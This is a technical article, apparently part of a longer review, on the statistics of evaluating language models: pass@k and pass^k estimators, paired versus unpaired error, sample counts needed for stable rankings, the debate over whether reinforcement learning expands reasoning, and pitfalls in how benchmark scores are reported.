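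The balance changes when we compare two models on the same questions, because a hard set lowers both scores and much of its effect cancels out of the difference. Wang works through an example with two models that are each right about half the time on HumanEval, the 164 programming problems on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex. A *paired* analysis compares the models question by question, while an unpaired one treats their scores as if they came from separate tests.

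| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one sample | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many samples | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one sample | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many samples | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

In paired comparisons, random variation in the models' outputs usually causes more error than the choice of questions. On MATH-500, the error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the sampling error. When Wang used the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model, it was only about a sixth of the sampling error. In that case, averaging 36 samples per question would cut the total error to about a quarter.

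Temperature also affects the balance. On CRUXEval, a set of questions about what short programs do, sampling error was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and question error was larger at 0.2, but the total barely changed. We would expect this if a lower temperature pushes p towards 0 or 1 and makes a model more like model B.

Pairing scores by task can determine whether a gain is statistically significant. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model on 104 booking tasks before and after reinforcement learning. Its success rate rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, and each figure had a standard error of more than 3 points. If the two scores had come from separate sets of tasks, the 9.3-point gain would have had a standard error of 4.8 points and fallen just short of significance. With pairing, the standard error was 1.1 points, so the gain was significant.

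Researchers sometimes estimate sampling error by running a whole test several times and comparing the total scores. Wang shows that measuring how much the results vary within each question, then averaging across questions, works much better. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

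Wang's measurements are for average accuracy, so the proportions may differ for pass@k. The same two-part split applies, but v becomes the variance of 1 − (1 − p)^k across questions, and the sampling term becomes the variance of each question's pass@k estimate, averaged across questions.

### Why pass@k is noisy when k is close to n

The unbiased estimate for one question averages over every possible set of k samples from the n available. These sets overlap, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent sets would. Milletarì and Kundu give the exact variance. For pass^k it is

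Σ from r = 1 to k of w_r × (p^(2k−r) − p^(2k)), where w_r = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)

Here w_r is the probability that two randomly chosen sets of k samples share exactly r samples. Two such sets contain 2k − r different samples, so both sets are entirely right with probability p^(2k−r). If they shared no samples, this probability would be p^(2k). The overlap adds the difference between these two probabilities to the variance. The formula for pass@k is the same, with 1 − p in place of p.

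When k equals n, there is only one possible set, so the estimate for each question is either 0 or 1. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimates for a question with p = 0.1, which has a true pass@10 of 0.65.

| Samples (n) | Pass@1 estimate | Pass@10 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.067 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.12 |

Doubling the samples from 10 to 20 cuts the variance of the pass@1 estimate by half and that of the pass@10 estimate by 62%. With ten samples, the pass@10 estimate is the same whether one or nine are right, so most of the data goes unused. Averaging over 100 such questions would divide the standard error of each estimate by 10.

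To use the formula, researchers have to replace p with the observed share of correct answers. If every sample for a question is wrong, the formula gives a standard error of 0, even though the model might succeed on its next attempt.

### How many samples a stable ranking needs

A Bayesian estimate avoids that false certainty. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, start by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update this with the results. After c right answers in n samples, the estimate of p is

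μ = (c + 1)/(n + 2), with a variance of μ(1 − μ)/(n + 3)

If none of ten samples is correct, the estimate is 0.083 with a standard deviation of 0.077, instead of 0 with no uncertainty. Averaging over the questions gives an overall score with a *credible interval*, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability if the starting assumption is reasonable.

The researchers ran 11 models 80 times on each problem from four mathematics competitions. They then resampled the results to see how many runs were needed for the ranking to match the 80-run ranking and stop changing. For HMMT 2025, the Bayesian score needed 44 runs on average, compared with about 70 for the best version of pass@k. For BrUMO 2025, the averages were 27 and about 49. In the least stable resample for AIME 2025, the ranking had not settled after 80 runs.

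Matching the exact order of 11 models is a strict test. The Bayesian ranking came close to that order much sooner, with a rank correlation above 0.9 after ten runs on all four competitions.

Hariri and colleagues prove that ranking by μ gives exactly the same order as ranking by average accuracy when every model has the same number of samples, so the faster convergence doesn't come from the Bayesian method itself. They also treated the ranking by average accuracy over the 80 runs as correct, which puts pass@k at a disadvantage because pass@k measures something else. Models A and B tie on pass@1, but model A is far ahead on pass@10, so a pass@10 ranking that put A first would not be wrong. The experiment supports using pass@1 to rank models by single-attempt accuracy, but it doesn't show that pass@k is a bad measure of success over several attempts.

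The credible intervals are a more useful contribution because they show which differences in rank are too small to trust. The 20 models tested on AIME 2025 had only 11 distinct ranks after allowing for uncertainty. In a simulation with 30 questions, two models had true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%. The better one ranked higher 84% of the time with 80 runs and 95% of the time with about 200.

However, the intervals cover only the error from sampling a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. If model B answered 30 questions 80 times each, its score would have a Bayesian standard deviation of about 0.002. As an estimate of its accuracy on new questions, the same score would have a standard error of 0.09, more than 40 times as large.

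### What n samples cannot show

Researchers often want to know pass@k for a k larger than the number of samples they can draw per question. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n samples per question generally determine pass@k only up to k = n, however many questions there are.

With n samples per question, we can count the share of questions with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n right answers. From these shares we can work out the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ, but no higher powers. Pass@k depends on the average of every power up to pᵏ.

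With one sample per question (n = 1), we can estimate only the average of p. Models A and B both get half their answers right, so their results look the same even on a million questions. But pass@2 is 0.75 for model A and 0.5 for model B. A second sample per question would reveal the difference, because model A would get both samples right on 25% of the questions and model B on 50%.

In special cases that most models don't fit, n samples per question can determine pass@k for every k. If a model answered an unlimited number of questions twice each, and its two answers to each were always both right or both wrong, then p, its chance of answering a given question correctly, could only be 0 or 1, and pass@k would be the same for every k.

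The theorem covers what we can learn by adding more questions drawn at random from a large pool. In a fixed list, each question has its own p, which we can estimate more precisely only by taking more samples on that question. Suppose a model fails a question 100 times in a row. A p of 3% would produce that result about 5% of the time, so we can't confidently rule out any p below 3%. Across that range, pass@1000 rises from 0 when p is 0 to almost 1 when p is 3%. A p of 0.1% would usually produce 100 failures in a row, and it gives a pass@1000 of 0.63.

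To see how much this matters on real tests, Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' published results, which have 10,000 samples per question. They calculated which values of pass@1000 would be compatible with the results if there were only 16 or 64 samples per question.

| Test and model | Pass@1000 from 10,000 samples | Possible range with 16 samples | Possible range with 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
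| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 93.3% | 83.2–99.9% | 93.2–93.4% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 96.9% | 92.5% to almost 100% | 96.8–96.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 99.8% | 99.5–99.8% | 99.8% |
| CodeContests (programming problems), Llama-3-70B | 28.7% | 22.5–49.7% | 28.7% |

The ranges look narrower when expressed as success rates than as failure rates. For Llama-3-70B on MATH, the highest possible failure rate with 16 samples is about 2,600 times the lowest. This difference could matter a great deal when estimating how often a safeguard holds after 1,000 attempts to break it.

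With 64 samples, the ranges shrink almost to single values, but these calculations assume that we know the exact share of questions with each number of right answers. Knowing that would take an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a real test with a limited number of questions, the researchers also give a deliberately cautious interval. With 16 samples on each of 128 MATH problems, a typical 95% interval for Llama-3-8B's pass@1000 runs from 58% to almost 100%.

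How quickly a range narrows depends on the whole distribution of p. On GSM8K, one question had a p of 0.13% and all the others had a p above 20%, so that question was easy to separate from the rest. On MATH, several questions had intermediate values that were harder to tell apart.

### Forecasts that add an assumption

Estimating pass@k for k larger than n requires an assumption about how p is distributed across questions, especially near 0. Schaeffer and colleagues assume a power law, in which the share of questions with p below x is proportional to x^α when x is small. The average failure rate then falls in proportion to k^(−α) when k is large. With α = 0.5, for example, halving the failure rate takes four times as many samples.

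The forecast can fail in either direction. If some questions have a p of exactly 0, the failure rate will never fall below the share of those questions. If no question has a p close to 0, the failure rate will eventually fall exponentially, much faster than a power law predicts. Singh and Singh constructed two distributions of p that give identical results with 64 samples per question. In one, the failure rate is 1/(k + 1), which is a power law for large k. In the other, p never falls below a fixed minimum, so the failure rate eventually falls exponentially. With 64 samples per question, testing more questions could not show which distribution describes a model.

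Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, instead assume that p follows a beta distribution. They estimate its two parameters, a and b, from the number of right answers to each question and give more samples to the hard questions. The predicted failure rate is

B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, a standard integral. For large k this is also a power law, with α equal to a. The extra assumption is that one smooth curve describes both the easy questions, which provide most of the data, and the very hard ones, which determine pass@k at large k.

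Singh and Singh tested this assumption by fitting a beta distribution to the results expected from 64 samples per question and using it to forecast the failure rate at k = 1,000. They did not test the full method, because every question had the same number of samples.

| Test and model | Failure rate estimated from 10,000 samples | Beta forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.0% | 4.3% |
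| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.001% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 68.1% | 72.3% |

The forecasts of pass@1000 were all within about 4 percentage points, which is accurate enough for many purposes. But on GSM8K the forecast failure rate was about 200 times too low, probably because a curve fitted to 126 fairly easy questions gives almost no probability to a single very hard one.

Even the 10,000-sample estimates depend on what is assumed about problems the model never solved. Llama-3-70B never solved 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems. Treating p as 0 on those problems gives the pass@1000 of 28.7% in the earlier table. Allowing for a small chance of success on each, as in the forecast comparison, raises it to about 32%.

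### Confidence in a question instead of an answer

Another way to predict pass@k is to estimate p, the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, without sampling repeatedly. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls a confidence score *capability-calibrated* if it matches p, and contrasts this with *response calibration*, which compares confidence with whether one particular answer is right.

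Each has its own Brier score. Suppose a model gives confidence s to a question before answering it. Its capability score is (s − p)². Its response score is the Brier score used so far, the average of (s − outcome)². By the same algebra that splits squared error into bias and variance,

response score = capability score + p(1 − p)

If p is 0.7 and the model's confidence is also 0.7, the capability score is a perfect 0 but the response score is 0.21. With a confidence of 0.9, they are 0.04 and 0.25. In both cases the response score is higher by 0.21, the variance of correctness, which no estimate made before the answer can remove. An estimate that depends on the answer can do better. For example, a perfect verifier would assign 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones, for a response score of 0.

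Yang and colleagues compared the two targets by predicting pass@k for each MATH-500 question in two ways. The first used a single marked answer, with p = 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The second used a *probe*, a simple linear model trained to estimate p from the language model's activations as it reads the question. The table gives the mean squared error of each method.

| Model | Single answer, pass@1 | Single answer, pass@64 | Probe, pass@1 | Probe, pass@64 |
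|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.035 | 0.080 | 0.037 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.054 | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.013 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.003 |

Predictions from a single answer get worse as k grows. One wrong answer leads to a predicted pass@64 of 0, but a model that is right only 10% of the time has a pass@64 of almost 1. The probe's errors shrink as k grows, partly because the task gets easier. When most questions have a pass@64 near 1, any prediction that isn't close to 0 will be nearly right.

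Asking a model how likely it is to solve a question was less dependable. On the MATH questions, gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence had a slightly better capability score than the probe (0.019 compared with 0.022, where lower is better). On AIME problems, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence scored 0.41, worse than the 0.28 expected from random numbers.

These estimates can also help divide a fixed number of samples among questions. Extra samples help little when p is close to 0 or 1, so a system can use them on the questions in between. With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, allocating samples by either the probe or stated confidence solved more problems than giving every question the same number.

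The limit on extrapolation also applies to probes. Yang and colleagues estimated p from 100 samples per question, usually too few to distinguish a p of 0 from a p of 0.1%. A probe trained on those estimates therefore has little information about which of the hardest questions the model would solve in 1,000 attempts.

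## How published scores have been used and disputed

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Researchers often use pass@k with a large k to estimate how many questions a model can solve at all. The best-known dispute over this practice concerns reinforcement learning in which a program checks a model's answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models scored higher with one sample, but the original models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

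Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model more likely to find answers it could already find, but reduces the range of questions it can solve.

A hypothetical ten-question test shows how such a reversal can happen. The original model has a success probability of 0.5 on six questions and 0.02 on the other four. Training raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0.001.

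| k | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 128 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 1 | almost 1 |

The four hard questions cause the whole reversal, but the trained model can still solve them, as the last row shows. We can't tell from a lower pass@128 whether a model has lost the ability to solve a question or just solves it less often.

Yue and colleagues also found that the original model solved nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved. For two of the problems, they found that the original model was about as likely to produce the trained model's solutions as its own more typical ones. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs varied as much as the original's did not close the gap at large k. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions had a higher pass@k than the original at every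 k tested.

### Right answers reached by faulty reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives the original model credit for right answers it reached by faulty reasoning. They propose *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts a sample only if both its answer and its reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. The solutions were too long and numerous to check by hand, so they had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge each one several times.

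Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. On ordinary pass@k, the original model caught up as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC, where the original model needs only a few attempts to succeed, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers differ too much from the training questions.

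They also explain how a reward for right answers can improve reasoning that nobody checks. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning does so 30% of the time. If half the samples reason correctly, the average reward is 0.6. Samples with correct reasoning average 0.3 above that and the others 0.3 below, so training favours correct reasoning. This fails on questions where faulty reasoning succeeds just as often. It can also be slow. In their training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier training questions correctly, but many of those answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

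Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions to questions that a model solved in fewer than 5% of samples, where lucky guesses should matter most. On GSM8K, the original model produced at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6.

These checks suggest that most of the original model's rare successes were not luck, but they cover very few questions. Wen and colleagues covered far more solutions and confirmed some of the judge's hardest decisions by hand. Still, a small judge might reject sound reasoning because it is badly laid out, which would count against the original model. Faulty reasoning probably explains part of the reversal on AIME, but it's hard to say how much.

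### Guessing when there are few possible answers

If a test has few possible answers, a model can score well at large k without any reasoning. The table shows the pass@k of a program that guesses each answer with equal probability.

| Possible answers | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (multiple choice) | 25% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 89% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6% | 64% |

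AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the last row applies to that exam. The 30-answer case is close to the probability problems Dragoi and colleagues used. On a harder version of these problems, the original model led the trained ones in pass@k at large k. But when they were compared on Cover@τ, the share of questions with a success probability of at least τ, its lead had disappeared by τ = 0.025. Nearly all of its advantage came from questions it answered correctly less than once in 40 attempts.

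Dragoi and colleagues also found that training methods rank differently under Cover@τ. The next table gives their results on integration problems for the original model and three standard reinforcement learning methods.

| Training | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% |

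GRPO gives the best pass@1, but the other two methods produce models that answer more questions reliably. All three beat the original model in every column.

Guessing can't be the full explanation, though, because Yue and colleagues found the same reversal in programming, where a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

### Questions gained and questions lost

A model's pass@k can fall even when the model has learned to solve some new questions, because the score reflects both gains and losses. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and tracked those that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model began to solve some of these early in training, but it stopped solving a larger number of other problems.

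Some of this movement must be chance, since a model with a success probability of 0.1% fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight of its samples were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the original model's on two difficult tests.

They attribute this to where training effort goes. If one of eight samples is right, the estimated success probability is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of almost 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256 much, but it can make the model's outputs less varied, so that it loses rare successes on other problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

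Their remedy gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves and skips those it often solves.

| Training | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| More weight on hard problems | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The new method kept most of the gain in pass@1 without the loss at k = 256. The AIME differences amount to only a few problems, because the exam has 30 and the three pass@256 scores correspond to 16, 14 and 19 solved.

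Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that some loss is unavoidable. Liu models a language model as choosing among several solution methods, with training shifting probability towards the methods that succeed most often. Suppose method A solves 60% of questions, method B solves the other 40%, and the model starts by using each half the time. Pass@1 is 0.5. If training raises the use of A to 90%, pass@1 rises to 0.58, but the chance of solving one of B's questions in a single attempt falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so pass@10 drops from almost 1 to 0.86.

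The proof requires each method to be the only way, or nearly the only way, to solve some questions. If one method is at least as good as the others on every question, training can favour it without lowering the chance of solving any question. A reversal at large k also requires the hardest questions to depend on below-average methods. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot expand the set of questions a model can solve, but this follows from the mathematical model's assumption that methods are fixed, so training can't improve one or add another.

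### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

The question is still open, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes it as debated. But several experiments now show where much of the improvement comes from.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 publicly released models with the models they were trained from, which already reasoned at length. Yang divided each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing more answers within the token limit, getting more of the finished answers right, and solving problems that the original model got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting the reverse cases, the third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang drew new samples or read the solutions.

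With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. On problems where the trained models had gained under the 4,000-token limit, they scored 0.68 and the original models scored 0.44. With 64,000 tokens, the original models scored 0.80. Much of an apparent gain in reasoning can therefore come from giving shorter answers. Yang's main physics set limits the third part because it includes only problems that a similar model sometimes solves, but Yang also checked that result on 671 unfiltered problems.

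*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found much the same on easier questions. At temperature 0, a small Qwen model solved 29 GSM8K problems after training that it had got wrong before. The original model solved all 29 within 64 samples. The paper adds that longer training can bring modest improvements in reasoning.

Results from a much larger model give some support for that. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They describe a first phase that expands what the model can solve and a second that makes it more reliable. This is one training run, and they still regard knowledge from the original training as a firm upper limit. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues more strictly that, without outside help, ordinary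 reinforcement learning can only use, keep or lose what the original model already contains.

On this evidence, most of the gain in small and medium-sized models comes from turning occasional successes into frequent ones. A reversal in pass@k doesn't show that reinforcement learning never adds anything, because a large k measures rare successes, including lucky ones, and no finite k can prove that a model is unable to solve a question. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) sensibly uses pass@k as one measure of what a model can solve, not as a definition of it.

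The reversal also matters less to most users than the dispute suggests. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model on 507 business tasks before and after reinforcement learning. Its success rate on a single attempt rose in all five areas of business, by 3.9 to 14.5 percentage points. At k = 5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at k = 20 the two versions scored almost the same. Someone who can't tell which of 20 attempts succeeded should still prefer the version with reinforcement learning.

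### When a verifier can pick the winner

Pass@k is the right score when there is a reliable way to identify a correct attempt. Brown and colleagues note that answers can be checked automatically in programming and formal proofs, so a higher pass@k means more problems solved in practice. In the bug-fixing experiment described earlier, their DeepSeek model with 250 attempts fixed considerably more bugs than the best single-attempt system of the time, which fixed 43%.

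A user with a verifier can also stop at the first success, and so draw fewer than k samples on average. If each sample has a 0.1 chance of success and the limit is ten samples, the user draws an average of 6.5. On questions the model can't solve, the user draws all k samples because every attempt fails.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* observes that a perfect verifier would let a user keep sampling until a correct answer appeared. A proof checker is close to a perfect verifier, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Unit tests and language models used as judges are much less reliable. Without a verifier, most of the gain from extra samples can be lost, as in Brown and colleagues' mathematics experiment.

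A program that passes good functional tests may still be insecure. Jiang and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Veracode that about 45% of AI-written programs that pass all their functional tests contain serious security flaws. A pass@k score based on those tests would count all of these programs as successes. The verifier has to check everything the user needs, including safety.

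### When every attempt has to work

Users of a customer service agent get one attempt, so pass@1 and pass^k suit them better than pass@k.

Pass^k measures the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task, though it is easy to misread as the chance of handling k customers in a row. GPT-4o's pass^8 on τ-bench was about 25%, but its chance of correctly handling eight customers with different tasks drawn at random is only about 2%. E-Bench results showed that newer agents such as Kimi-K3 also often fail to repeat a success.

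Pass^k also covers only one part of reliability. Milletarì and Kundu report that Rabanser and colleagues divide agent reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and find that more capable agents are not always correspondingly more reliable. Repeating an identical task tests consistency, but it doesn't show whether the agent copes with a changed prompt or how much damage it does when it fails.

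Jiang and colleagues came across a possible example of poor robustness when they ran one Claude model under two agent names, with eight attempts at each of ten programming tasks. Its pass@5 was 0.988 under one name and 0.793 under the other, and the name in the system prompt was the only intended difference. The gap equals about two of the ten tasks, so a larger test is needed to check it. Repeating either prompt alone would not have revealed the gap.

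### How developers report their scores

In February 2025, the AI company xAI published a chart in which two Grok 3 models beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025. OpenAI employees objected that Grok's highest scores were cons@64, the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 samples per problem, and that the chart left out o3-mini-high's cons@64 score. With one sample per problem, o3-mini-high scored higher than both Grok models. Igor Babuschkin of xAI replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, although those compared OpenAI's own models.

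Scores with and without voting are both legitimate, but comparing one with the other isn't. In the earlier example with two possible answers, a model with a 0.6 probability of answering correctly reached 90% by taking a majority vote over 40 samples. Two identical models could therefore score 30 points apart if only one of them used voting.

When a score has no label saying how it was computed, its decimals can sometimes help identify the method. Tang and colleagues report that their trillion-parameter model scored 89.06% on AIME 2024 after the first stage of training. The test has 30 problems, so a single run or one majority vote per problem can only produce multiples of 3.33 points. The figure must therefore be an average over repeated runs. It matches 1,710 correct answers out of 1,920, which is consistent with 64 samples per problem, as are the other three AIME scores in the same comparison.

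Milletarì and Kundu criticize benchmark reports for emphasizing a single record score without reporting its uncertainty. They cite Bjarnason and colleagues, who found that small reported improvements on SWE-bench Verified can be about as large as the variation between runs. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so a lead of one percentage point is five tasks.

Repeated sampling from one finished model can't reveal variation between training runs. The DAPO paper reported a pass@1 above 50% on AIME 2024. Wen and colleagues followed the published recipe for more than two weeks on 32 chips and reached about 44%, close to what another group had obtained. An error bar on the original score would not have covered this difference, because it would describe one trained model and not the training method.

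### Checks for the reader

These questions cover most of the ways in which a published score can mislead:

1. Which score is it? "Accuracy" may mean pass@1, a majority vote or the best of several attempts. A figure labelled pass@k shows how often a right answer appears among the samples, not how often a user receives one.
2. What are k and n, and how many questions are there? If n equals k, the estimate for each question is only 0 or 1. A small set of questions can also put models in the wrong order. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the test grew to 500.
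3. What counts as a success? In a trial by Jiang and colleagues, an agent's fixes for five software bugs passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests, but only one bug was fully fixed. Chen, Zheng and colleagues accept a mathematics solution if any of its marked answers is right, which lets a model offer more than one.
4. Who selects the answer? If the selection uses the test's own answer key, users won't be able to reproduce it. If it uses a judge or a set of tests, look for the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts.
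5. What would guessing score at the same k? A pass@64 of 89% means little when there are 30 possible answers, but it would be impressive for programs that must pass a thorough set of tests.
6. What were the temperature and the token limit? A setting chosen to raise pass@100 can lower pass@1, and a short limit favours models that write less. Using identical settings for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison if the settings suit only one of them.
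7. What do the error bars cover? They may describe repeated sampling on fixed questions, the choice of questions, or both. For two models on the same test, the error of the difference between them matters more than the error of each score.
8. Did the models have the same resources? A vote of 64 uses about 64 times as many tokens as one sample of the same length. A cheap model with many attempts may still be the better purchase, but the comparison should give the total cost, including the cost of checking the answers.
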